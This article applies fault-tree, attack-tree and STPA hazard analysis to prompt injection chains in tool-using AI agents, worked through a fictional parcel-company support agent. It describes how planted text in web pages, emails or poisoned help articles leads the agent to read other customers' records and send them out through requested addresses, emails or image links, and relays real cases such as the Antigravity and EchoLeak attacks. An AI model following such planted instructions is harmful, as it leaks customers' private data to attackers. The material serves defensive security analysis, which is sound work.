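# Hazard analysis of prompt injection chains in tool-using AI agents

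## What is a prompt injection chain, and what does a hazard analysis of one produce?

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions. A prompt injection chain is a sequence of steps that starts when an outsider plants such text, runs through one or more actions of an AI agent, and ends in harm. In a plain chatbot, the usual result of prompt injection is a bad answer. An agent can also query databases, open web pages and send messages, so planted text can set off a series of actions that are often harmful only in combination. For example, a support agent may look up customer records and open web pages as part of its ordinary work, but if it copies a record into the address of a page it opens, whoever runs the page receives the record.

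Hazard analysis is the engineering practice of working out, before an accident, how a system could cause one. Its methods come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and are decades older than language models. Researchers have begun adapting them to agents that call tools, as Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) do with one method in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) says prompt injection was first identified in 2022 and objects that people still document attacks mostly as verbatim strings, even though many different wordings can lead a model to take the same action. A hazard analysis instead records the action and the conditions that made it possible.

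### How an agent works

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that "agent" has no settled definition and offers a loose one. A narrow definition works best for studying chains: an agent is a language model run in a loop, where it can call tools and read their results before acting again. A tool call is a request by the model, such as to read a database or send an email, that ordinary software carries out.

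He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop out formally. At step *t* the model has a working text before it, which engineers call the context:

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

Here $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the model's earlier actions and the $O$ terms are everything the tools have returned so far. The model produces its next action from this text. The action may contain tool calls, each with a tool name and arguments. Software executes the calls and appends the results to the text, and the model runs again. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call.

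Many agents also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the working text. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat retrieval as an optional stage that can run on every turn of the agent's loop. They report that most of the literature treats retrieved documents as trusted, but they rate these documents as only partly trusted. The difference matters a good deal for an agent that writes to the same store it later searches.

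Developers can connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The program that contains the model, called the host, connects to servers, which can each offer tools to call, data to read and ready-made prompts. Doshi and colleagues see a danger in making tools so easy to add, because the tools can then interact in ways nobody anticipated. Under the safety rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), hosts must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and should distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless the description comes from a trusted server. The consent rule does little to protect an agent that answers customers' emails overnight, because the customer is the only person available to consent.

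The standard also leaves gaps that matter for chains. Doshi and colleagues found in January 2026 that it offered only minimal, optional labels on tools, so a host could not rely on them to identify confidential data or output from untrusted sources. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Enforcing a rule about the order of calls, such as "no web requests after reading a record", requires a separate program that tracks the whole sequence.

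### Why injection is hard to remove

In direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction. In indirect injection, the instruction is in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. He and colleagues describe an email assistant whose user asks for a summary of the day's unread messages. One message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. In their notation, the attacker has changed one observation $O_t$, and therefore the working text $H_{t+1}$, without altering the model or breaking into any system.

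Conventional programs take different kinds of input through separate interfaces. Wang and colleagues describe an agent as keeping the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' results in a single memory, with textual markers between them. The model processes all of it as one sequence, so text written by an outsider can imitate the form and tone of a legitimate instruction. *AgentSys* (2026) treats persistence as a critical feature of indirect injection, because text that enters the memory at one step can still influence the model several steps later.

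An experiment by Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, bears on whether a model that follows an injected prompt is disobeying a rule or mistaking data for instructions. They gave an agent a confidential value and let it read web content that an attacker controlled. Basic attacks never extracted the value, while attacks that reframed the request succeeded 31.9% of the time. When they deleted the policy that told the model to keep the value secret, the basic attacks still failed every time and the reframed ones rose only to 38.1%, a difference within the margin of error. If the attacks had worked by overcoming the policy, removing it should have made far more difference. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model confuses instructions with data. When they separated the two into different channels, 38.8% of attacks still succeeded, though some of the other defences they tried did better.

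Filters that look for suspicious phrases can also miss injections written as ordinary text. He et al. give an example that describes a routine procedure for new staff, in which someone must collect the messages from every Slack channel and send them to an outside address for audit. The text doesn't contain "ignore your instructions", and it got past a published detector.

Better engineering of the working text would not eliminate prompt injection, because agents have to act on what they read. The support agent should use a customer's email to decide which parcel to look up, and a coding agent should use a configuration file to decide what to do next. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing such input but fail on tasks that depend on it. He and colleagues exclude from their defence the extreme case in which a user tells an agent to complete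 the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit. In that case, an attacker only has to add an item to the list.

### A parcel company's support agent

For example, a fictional parcel company has an AI support agent that reads customers' emails and answers them by email or in a chat window. The agent has six tools.

| Tool | What it does | Can it bring in an outsider's text? | Can it carry data out? |
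|---|---|---|---|
| `search_articles` | Searches the company's help articles | Yes, if an outsider's words have got into an article | No |
| `save_article` | Stores a solved case as a new help article | Not directly, but the stored text comes back through `search_articles` | No |
| `fetch_page` | Opens a web address and returns the page's text | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |
| `read_record` | Returns a customer's record | No, company staff write the records | No |
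| `send_email` | Sends an email to any address | No | Yes |
| `reply_in_chat` | Writes to the customer in the chat window | No | Yes, to the customer and through image links |

When a reply contains an image link, the customer's chat program automatically requests the image from whatever server the link points to, and the image's address can contain data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) lists image loading in chat windows among the ways of sending data out that attackers have already demonstrated.

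The loss to prevent is a customer's records reaching anyone outside the company except that customer. One chain that leads to this loss follows.

1. An outsider emails the company about a damaged parcel and includes a link to a "damage report".
2. The agent calls `fetch_page` on the link, as it would for any customer who sent one.
3. The page describes a crushed box. Further down it claims that damage cases require a comparison with three other customers, whose numbers it gives, and that the agent must submit their details to a checking service by opening an address on the same site.
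4. This text is now part of the working text. The model calls `read_record` three times.
5. The model calls `fetch_page` again. The address it requests has the three customers' names and street addresses appended after a question mark, in the place where web forms normally put their contents.
6. The outsider reads the names in the server's log. The agent emails a courteous reply about the damaged parcel.

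No tool malfunctions. The agent routinely opens links and reads records, and only the arguments of these calls are unusual. He et al. distinguish attacks that need extra tools from attacks that only change the arguments of tools the task already uses. They consider the second kind harder to defend against because removing unneeded tools does not help.

The chain uses `fetch_page` twice, to bring in the instructions at step 2 and to send out the records at step 5. A designer who thinks of it as a reading tool is likely to miss the second use, because a request for a page also sends information to whoever runs the server. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a similar five-stage chain, which starts with a planted address that the system fetches automatically and ends with data leaving in the query parameters of a later request. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers now stop their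 agents from automatically fetching any address that is not already publicly indexed. This would probably block step 5, because an address the model had just composed could not already be indexed.

### Working from the loss or from the parts

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a loss as anything unacceptable to a system's stakeholders, such as a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The handbook distinguishes the two because designers control only the system. For example, engineers can prevent a nuclear plant from releasing radioactive material, but they can't control the wind direction after a release.

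The parcel company cannot control what strangers write. The hazard is that the agent's working text contains both a customer's record and words that some other outsider could have written, while the agent still has a tool that can send data out. On most days nobody has planted an attack and no harm follows. Practitioners call nearly the same combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating outside. The Frontier Model Forum relays a proposal that no agent should have all three at once, and acknowledges that this makes agents less useful.

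An analyst can look for the causes of a loss in two directions. In bottom-up, or inductive, analysis, the analyst starts with a fault in one component and works out its effects on the whole system. In top-down, or deductive, analysis, the analyst starts with the loss and works out what could have caused it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1981) compares the deductive approach to the work of Sherlock Holmes.

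In a bottom-up study of the support agent, an analyst would examine how each of the six tools might fail. This would reveal problems such as a `save_article` that overwrites good articles, but it could easily miss the chain above, where every tool did what its designers intended. Leveson (2026) makes the same criticism of failure-based methods in general in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, arguing that software mostly causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe. In a top-down study, the analyst starts with a record outside the company and lists the ways it could have got there, by email, in a chat reply, in an image link or in a requested address. For each route, the analyst then asks how the record entered the working text and whose words caused it to be sent. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on agents, works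 downward in this way from an impact to concrete entry points, such as a support email.

An analysis that starts from the loss also finds routes that involve no attacker, which a search for injections would miss. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent whose user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same hour as a work meeting. The agent resolves the clash and discloses the details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

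An analyst who works top-down sees only what leads to the chosen loss. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree, the diagram such an analysis usually produces, covers only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. The result also depends heavily on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the chat program falls outside it, the analysis misses the exit through image links, even though that exit still exists. The 1981 handbook gives a numerical example of this kind of mistake. Suppose designers duplicate a safeguard and cut the probability of the failures they are studying from one in a thousand to one in a million. If they left out other failures with a probability of one in ten thousand, those failures now dominate, and the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the calculation suggests.

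### What the analyst ends up with

A hazard analysis mainly produces a list of combinations of events, each sufficient to cause the loss. Fault-tree texts call a combination with no unnecessary events a minimal cut set. The minimal cut set for the chain above has four events, and preventing any one of them stops that chain. An outsider must control a page that the agent opens, the model must follow the instructions on it, `read_record` must return the records of people other than the sender, and `fetch_page` must accept an address that the model has composed.

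The analysis also produces a record of the assumptions behind the list. The parcel company's analyst assumed that the agent has all six tools in every conversation, that only staff write customer records, and that the company's network lets the agent request any address. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document such assumptions from the first step. Leveson's practical reason is that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions on which a design's safety rested. If the company later lets customers add delivery notes to their own records, `read_record` will start to bring in text from outsiders, and the list will be out of date.

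The analysis also yields constraints, which are conditions the system must satisfy to avoid the hazard. Leveson and Thomas derive them by negating the hazard: a customer's record must not be in the working text alongside another outsider's words while a tool that sends data out is available. Doshi and colleagues refine such goals into rules that software can check, such as requiring that no call to `send_email` include data private to someone other than the recipient. They want a program outside the agent to intercept each call and apply the rule, because nobody can verify how a model will interpret a requirement written in prose.

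A constraint that blocks one chain may not block another. If the company limits `read_record` to the record of the customer whose case is open, the damage-report chain stops at step 4. But the agent may also save an outsider's email, including its instructions, in a help article after closing the case. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the article while helping a different customer, whose record it is allowed to read, and puts that record into an image link in its reply. Blocking this chain requires a separate constraint, either on what `save_article` may store or on which image links the chat program will load.

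## How does an analyst work backwards from a loss to the chains that cause it?

The damage-report chain and the help-article chain each came from imagining one attack from start to finish. An analyst who works that way can't tell how many other chains exist. A tree makes the search more systematic. The analyst writes the loss, called the top event, at the top of a page and its immediate causes underneath, then asks what could cause each of those, and stops when more detail would not help. The causes at the bottom of the tree are called basic events.

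NASA traces fault trees to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. Early in the Apollo project, the calculated chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back safely was so low that NASA turned away from numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* followed in 1981. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) described a similar diagram for computer security, with an attacker's goal at the top. In a conference talk scheduled for November, Vukmirovic (2026), a head of information security, proposes combining the two for AI agents, using attack trees to find the routes to a bad outcome and fault trees to decide which routes to close first.

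### How gates combine events

Gates show how the events on one level of a fault tree produce the event above them. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The *Fault Tree Handbook* illustrates both with a reactor that gets its water from two parallel pumps through a single valve. No water arrives if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail.

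According to the handbook, an event under an OR gate should be a more specific version of the event above it, rather than a cause of it. For example, "a record leaves by email" is a more specific version of "a record leaves the company". But "the agent opens a hostile page" is only a partial cause, because the model must still follow the page's instructions and read a record. An analyst who puts it directly under an OR gate has left out the AND gate that should join these events.

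Injection chains consist mostly of AND gates, since each step is usually harmless alone. Similarly, NASA's handbook says that in physical systems, a combination of several likely and "nearly benign events" is often worse for safety than one rare mishap. A tree can also include events in which nothing broke. The handbook gives the example of a drawbridge that rises because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge worked, so this is not a failure, but the handbook counts it as a fault and puts it in the tree. An agent's call to `fetch_page` with a customer's name in the address belongs in a tree for the same reason.

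An ordered-AND gate, which the handbook calls a PRIORITY AND gate, requires its events to happen in a particular order. The handbook says analysts seldom need one. They need it more often with agents, because a model can only follow text it has already received, and a web request can only carry a record that is already in the working text. The record may arrive before or after the planted text. A plain AND gate is enough to list the combinations that cause a loss, but an analyst needs the order to judge a rule such as "no web requests after reading a record".

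### When an attacker chooses the events

Engineers developed fault trees for parts that fail by chance. If two amplifiers back each other up, each has a one-in-a-thousand probability of failing, and they fail independently, then the probability that both fail is one in a million. But an attacker can cause both failures on purpose, and can try again after a failed attempt.

Schneier gives each leaf of the tree a value, such as "possible" or "impossible", or a cost to the attacker. An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker must pay for all of them. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker will pick that one. In his example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises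 only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker hires thugs to threaten the person instead. The value of a countermeasure therefore depends on the next cheapest route as well as the one it closes.

Schneier also asks who the attacker is. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. Knowing the attacker rules out more branches of the tree for a safe than for a support agent, because planting text may require only an email account.

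Opinions differ on how far engineering habits carry over to AI. An article in the *Economist* recommended that AI developers copy Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", rejects this for security in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, because if 1% of attacks can get through, an attacker will find one of them. This is a strong objection to stacking filters that share the same weakness. It is a weaker objection to redundancy in general, because wording an email cleverly enough to pass a filter does not help an attacker get past a network rule that blocks unknown addresses.

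### The support agent's tree

The top event determines which causes the tree can include. According to the handbook, a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. "Customer records leave the company" is too general because it would include burglary and theft by staff, while "Customer records leave through `fetch_page`" is too specific because it would exclude every other route. The parcel company's analyst can use "text planted by an attacker makes the agent send someone else's record to the attacker". Disclosures that involve no attacker, such as the calendar agent's email about a medical appointment, fall outside this event and need a separate tree.

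Schneier writes his attack tree for the email encryption program PGP as an outline, because a complex tree is easier to write that way than to draw. An outline also works for tracing a loss back to the prompt injection chains that cause it.

- Planted text makes the agent send someone else's record to the attacker (AND)
  - The planted text enters the working text (OR)
    - $E_1$: in an email
    - $E_2$: in a help article
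    - $E_3$: in a web page
  - $M$: the model follows the planted text
  - $R$: `read_record` returns the record of someone other than the attacker
  - The record reaches the attacker (OR)
    - $X_1$: in an email sent with `send_email`
    - $X_2$: in an address requested with `fetch_page`
    - $X_3$: in the address of an image that the chat program loads

The tree has eight basic events. An analyst could break most of them down further, for example by asking how an outsider's words get into a help article. $M$ is harder to break down because information about how the model responds to planted text is missing. The analyst can mark it with a diamond, the handbook's symbol for an event left undeveloped because it matters little or because the information is unavailable.

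### Nine minimal cut sets

The handbook's water system has two minimal cut sets, or combinations with no unnecessary events: the valve alone, and the pair of pumps. To find them in a larger tree, the analyst writes each gate as an expression in Boolean algebra, where a plus sign means OR and a product means AND. For the support agent, the top event $T$ is

$$T = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3)\, M\, R\, (X_1 + X_2 + X_3)$$

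Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\begin{aligned}
T ={}& E_1MRX_1 + E_1MRX_2 + E_1MRX_3 \\
&+ E_2MRX_1 + E_2MRX_2 + E_2MRX_3 \\
&+ E_3MRX_1 + E_3MRX_2 + E_3MRX_3
\end{aligned}$$

Each of the nine products is a minimal cut set of four events. The damage-report chain is $E_3MRX_2$ and the help-article chain is $E_2MRX_3$. The analyst can derive the other seven from the algebra without having to think of them first. One of these, $E_1MRX_1$, is simpler than either original chain, since the attacker sends an email asking for other customers' details and receives them by email. The analyst should still check that each combination can occur. $E_1MRX_3$, for example, requires a case that began by email to continue in the chat window.

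The algebra does not represent time, so simplifying an expression can remove a real chain from the list. Suppose the analyst develops the article route and finds that it begins with an outsider's email, which `save_article` then stores (call the storing $S$). If the analyst labels that email $E_1$ again, the entry routes become $E_1 + E_1S + E_3$. The law of absorption reduces this to $E_1 + E_3$, removing the article route, because an email is sufficient whether or not it is stored. But the stored email arrived weeks earlier, in a different conversation, so a control that monitors conversations containing outsiders' emails would stop $E_1$ and miss the article. To prevent this, the handbook recommends stating in each event what happens and when. "An email in the current case" and "an email in an earlier case" are then different events, and both routes remain in the list.

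### Four blocking sets

A blocking set is a smallest set of basic events whose prevention makes the top event impossible. The handbook, which calls it a minimal path set, finds it by negating the expression for the top event. Negation turns every OR into an AND and every AND into an OR. With a prime to mean that an event does not occur, the support agent's tree gives

$$T' = E_1'E_2'E_3' + M' + R' + X_1'X_2'X_3'$$

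The company can therefore prevent the loss in any of four ways: keep planted text out of emails, articles and web pages; ensure the model never follows planted text; keep the agent away from other people's records; or close all three exits.

The sets differ a lot in what they would cost. The agent exists to read customers' emails, so the company can't close every entry. Nobody can currently guarantee that a model will never follow planted text. The three exits are more promising, because ordinary software outside the model can control them, but the company has to close all of them. Suppose it blocks any email that contains someone else's record and stops the chat program from loading outside images. Three minimal cut sets remain:

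$$E_1MRX_2 + E_2MRX_2 + E_3MRX_2$$

After two of the three exits are closed, the loss is still possible, and each remaining chain still needs four events. An attacker who knows about `fetch_page` can use that exit, so closing the other two does not hinder that attacker. Closing them would reduce the risk by about two-thirds if the exits were parts that failed at random, and all equally rarely.

Removing `fetch_page` altogether has a larger effect than closing any one entry or exit. It deletes both $E_3$ and $X_2$, because the same tool brings in web pages and sends out addresses, and leaves four cut sets:

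$$(E_1 + E_2)\,M\,R\,(X_1 + X_3)$$

Closing only the web exit would have left six chains. Removing the tool also reduces the number of exits the company needs to close from three to two, but the agent can no longer look at the photographs and reports that honest customers link to.

The blocking set with the single event $R$ looks like the best bargain of all, and here the tree is misleading. The obvious control, limiting `read_record` to the customer whose case is open, does not stop the help-article chain, where the open case is the victim's own. The analyst should split $R$ into two events: the agent reads the record of a customer outside the case ($R_1$), or the record of the customer whose case it is ($R_2$). If the attacker opened the case in the email and web routes, those routes need $R_1$, while the article route can use either. The tree now has twelve minimal cut sets, and the obvious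 control leaves three of them:

$$E_2MR_2X_1 + E_2MR_2X_2 + E_2MR_2X_3$$

A blocking set works only if each control prevents its corresponding event in the tree. Limiting `send_email` to the person who opened the case may fail, because that person may be the attacker.

### Chains that share events

Every chain through the support agent uses one entry and one exit, so the company gains little from closing only one entry or one exit. Trees whose routes overlap more can have smaller blocking sets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through an example in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents and later makes them destroy data. Matsuoka found no documented incident that followed the whole path, but the example's structure is useful apart from the scenario.

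Six events are common to all of Matsuoka's chains: the instruction is present, it survives, something activates it, the agent has authority to act, a target is within reach, and recovery fails. Write $K$ for all six together. The attack can then reach many agents in three ways. The instruction can come with software that they all install ($R_I$), or someone can plant it later in places such as shared memory ($R_S$). Both of these routes also need a trigger that reaches the agents widely ($R_T$). Alternatively, the agents can pass the attack to one another ($R_P$). This gives

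$$T = K\,(R_I R_T + R_S R_T + R_P)$$

There are three minimal cut sets and eight blocking sets. Six of the blocking sets consist of a single common event, because preventing any one of these events is enough. The other two are $\{R_T, R_P\}$ and $\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$. The first can close three routes with two controls because two of the routes depend on the same trigger. Matsuoka calls the eight blocking sets "minimal cut sets", which means the opposite in fault-tree usage, so readers of both literatures need to check which meaning applies. He also warns that his expressions show which conditions must hold together and are not products of probabilities.

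His blocking sets are logically equivalent, but some are more reliable in practice. Software outside the model can reliably withhold authority or protect a target, whereas detecting a hidden instruction depends on judging what text means or where it came from. The exits in the parcel company's tree differ from $M$ in the same way.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two as trees

Few developers draw a tree for every agent, and some rely on short design rules instead. Reading each rule as a very small tree makes it easier to see what the rule leaves out.

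Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. As a tree, this is one AND gate with three events, so it has one minimal cut set and three blocking sets of one event each. The support agent's tree reduces to this form if the analyst merges the three entries into "untrusted content", merges the three exits into "a way to send data out", and assumes that $M$ will occur. Willison makes the last assumption because attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and nobody can be confident that a model will refuse all of them.

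Real attacks fit the pattern closely. Willison (2025) relays a case in which the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type in an online integration guide. The instructions led Google's Antigravity, a programming environment, to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. In another case, a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub supplied all three conditions. It could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private code, and publish that code in a proposed change.

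Willison says the way out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, and vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by closing it. But "a way out" is an OR gate with many events beneath it. Willison includes web requests, images and even links a user might click, and describes the possibilities as almost limitless. A developer who follows the rule still has to list these routes, so using a three-event tree postpones much of the work of building a larger one.

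The trifecta concerns data theft only. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, is broader. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

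An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Each "or" in the rule is an OR gate, so the tree expands to four combinations. Untrusted input with private data and external communication is Willison's trifecta. The other three combine untrusted input with private data and a change of state, sensitive systems and external communication, or sensitive systems and a change of state. If the parcel company gave its agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, planted text could redirect parcels without any data leaving the company. Blocking every route by which data could leave would satisfy Willison's rule but still allow this loss, while Meta's rule would require supervision.

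Neither rule covers an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things but has no access to anything private. Meta's original diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe". Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent combining untrusted input with the ability to change things can still do harm. One of the rule's authors agreed, revised the diagram, and described the rule as a minimum rather than a sufficient level of security. The parcel company could have this problem with an agent that only turns customers' emails into help articles. An attacker's email might lead the agent to publish an article telling customers to pay a delivery fee into the attacker's account.

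| Loss | Does the lethal trifecta cover it? | Does the Rule of Two cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent send records to an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Planted text makes the agent change addresses in customer records | No | Yes |
| Planted text makes an agent with no private access publish a false article | No | No |
| The agent confuses two customers, with no planted text | No | No |

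Applying the Rule of Two to each session separately can also fail to stop a chain that spans sessions. Suppose the company splits the work between two agents. One reads outsiders' emails and writes help articles, so it has properties A and C. The other reads records and help articles and writes to customers about delayed parcels, but never receives messages from them. If the company regards its own articles as trustworthy, the second agent has only B and C. Both agents follow the rule, but the help-article chain still runs through them. The internal coding agent in Meta's example filters its data by author. That filter would stop the chain only if each article recorded which outsiders' words it contains.

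Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it, and that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective for an agent that runs in the background. The rule also isn't meant to cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Where the leaves come from

The algebra finds every combination of the events in a tree, but it can't add an event that the analyst left out. To find the leaves, Schneier has the analyst think of every attack on each goal, give the tree to someone else to extend, and repeat the process, possibly for months. He concedes that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Analysts can reuse finished trees inside larger ones, so an omission in one tree may spread to others.

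Data-flow diagrams make the search depend less on imagination. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) starts with a map of an agent's components, the data that moves between them and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. He then lists every channel through which hostile content could enter, including tool results, retrieved documents and messages from other agents, and follows each one through planning, tool calls and memory. He builds attack trees only for the most dangerous paths. An analyst can read each arrow that carries an outsider's words towards the model as a possible entry leaf, and each arrow that leaves the system as a possible exit.

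Security teams often examine these maps with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Schneider argues that STRIDE can miss chains if the team applies it to one component at a time. In his hypothetical review of an email assistant, every component passes because the mailbox has proper authentication, the retrieval step filters its inputs, access controls protect the model and the tools check permissions. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim, worked by moving the system through legitimate states like these. In Schneider's view, STRIDE works better when the team applies it to a whole attack path, though the team must find the path first.

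Public catalogues provide leaves that a team might not have thought of. The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of ten main risks for agents, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Schneider tags each node in a tree with the matching OWASP risk. In the parcel company's tree, the article route would match "Memory and Context Poisoning", and the step where the model follows planted text would match "Agent Goal Hijack". If a listed risk matches no node, the analyst looks at the tree again. But the entries are general, and the parcel company could not learn from them that its chat program loads images automatically.

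The catalogues also change. In May 2026 OWASP published a mapping from its ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Schneider reports that the mapping lists eight gaps in the standard and cites at least one requirement that has since been retired. He therefore advises teams to record the tree as the justification for any control that no requirement covers. Otherwise, someone who later aligns the controls with the standard might remove that control.

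It is easy to miss leaves when drawing a tree, as the parcel company's example shows. Its tree has no entry for the chat window, where an attacker can plant text if customers can type there. It also has no exit for a link that the customer clicks, or for the chat reply itself, which an attacker posing as a customer could read. Adding these leaves gives four entries and five exits, and raises the number of minimal cut sets from nine to twenty if every combination is feasible. If the company had closed only the original three exits, its proof that the tree was blocked would be correct, but an attacker could still read customers' addresses in the chat window.

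## What does an analysis of control loops find that a tree leaves out?

The parcel company's tree lacked some leaves because nobody had thought to write those events down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives the analyst a fixed set of questions to ask about every command, so finding a hazard depends less on having imagined the attack. A tree shows how events combine to cause a loss, whereas an analyst using STPA looks for a controller, which may be a person or a program, that gives the wrong command for the circumstances, often because its information is wrong or missing.

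Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in their sensors, and the software treated these as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. An analyst looking for a broken part would have found none, but asking what information the software needed before shutting off the engines would have given a better chance of seeing the problem.

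STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies commands that would be unsafe, and works out why they might occur.

### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas derive losses from what people value. The parcel company's customers value their privacy, and they also want to hear about changes to their deliveries. This gives two losses:

- L1: someone outside the company obtains another person's customer record.
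- L2: a customer misses a parcel because the company did not tell them about a change.

Each loss has a hazard that can lead to it:

- H1: the support system releases a customer's record to a recipient it has not confirmed as that customer.
- H2: the support system has news that a customer needs and does not pass it on in time.

Neither hazard's description includes an attacker, the model or a tool. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave causes out at this stage, because naming one makes the others easier to overlook. The combination described earlier, in which the working text contains a record and another outsider's words while a tool can send data out, is a narrower state that can lead to H1.

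### Who commands whom

A control structure is a diagram of a system's commands and the information that comes back. By convention, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In the parcel company's diagram, the operator is at the top, meaning the staff who write the agent's standing instructions, choose its tools and can switch it off. The model is below the operator and issues tool calls, which the software below it carries out. The outside world of mail servers, websites and customers is at the bottom. Emails, web pages and tool results travel up to the model, while logs and complaints travel up to the operator.

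The model therefore controls the tools and is itself controlled by the operator. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives this double role as one reason for applying STPA to AI systems. A downward arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. The analyst considers later whether the recipient will obey it.

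Every controller acts on a process model, which is its information about what it controls. Leveson and Thomas call this information "beliefs", whether the controller is a pilot or a set of automatic brakes. The support agent gets most of this information from its working text, including which customer opened the case, which address belongs to that customer and which sentences came from the company.

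STPA also distinguishes commands from other signals that cause a response. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, even though the pilot has no authority over it. Similarly, a customer's email may properly cause the support agent to look up a parcel, but it gives the customer no authority over what the agent does with other people's records. In these terms, a prompt injection is feedback that the model treats as a command.

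Drawing the diagram can also reveal missing feedback. Leveson and Thomas start with a controller's responsibility, identify the information needed to carry it out, and then look for a source of that information. If the agent must send each record only to the customer it describes, it needs information about who owns an address, but none of the six tools checks this. The operator also lacks feedback if staff see only the agent's replies. After the damage-report chain, they would see a courteous email about a parcel but not the page request that carried three customers' details.

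Feedback can also arrive too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two other methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. Working from public documents, they found that monitoring delays can make an otherwise valid command ineffective, and they questioned whether a 30-minute delay is short enough given how fast agents act. The damage-report chain takes only a few tool calls, so staff who read the logs half an hour later could switch the agent off but could not recover the records. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published frameworks named someone with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with authority to reduce it. The parcel company should know who can remove the agent's access to `fetch_page`, including at night and on weekends.

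### Putting `send_email` through the four kinds

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should be withheld, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. For `send_email`, the analyst might write the following entries.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
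|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not email a customer whose delivery date has changed. | H2 |
| Given | The agent emails a customer's record to an address that belongs to someone else. | H1 |
| Given | The agent emails the right customer but includes another customer's details. | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent emails a record before anything has confirmed who owns the address. | H1 |
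| Wrong time or order | The agent emails a customer about a new delivery date after that date has passed. | H2 |
| Wrong duration | This does not apply to a single email. If the agent could start a series of updates, it might continue them after the customer had given up the address. | H1 |

The context should describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent emails a record to an address it wrongly believes is the customer's" includes one explanation, so the analyst might not look for others. Reversing each entry gives a constraint, such as "the agent must not email a record until something has confirmed who owns the address".

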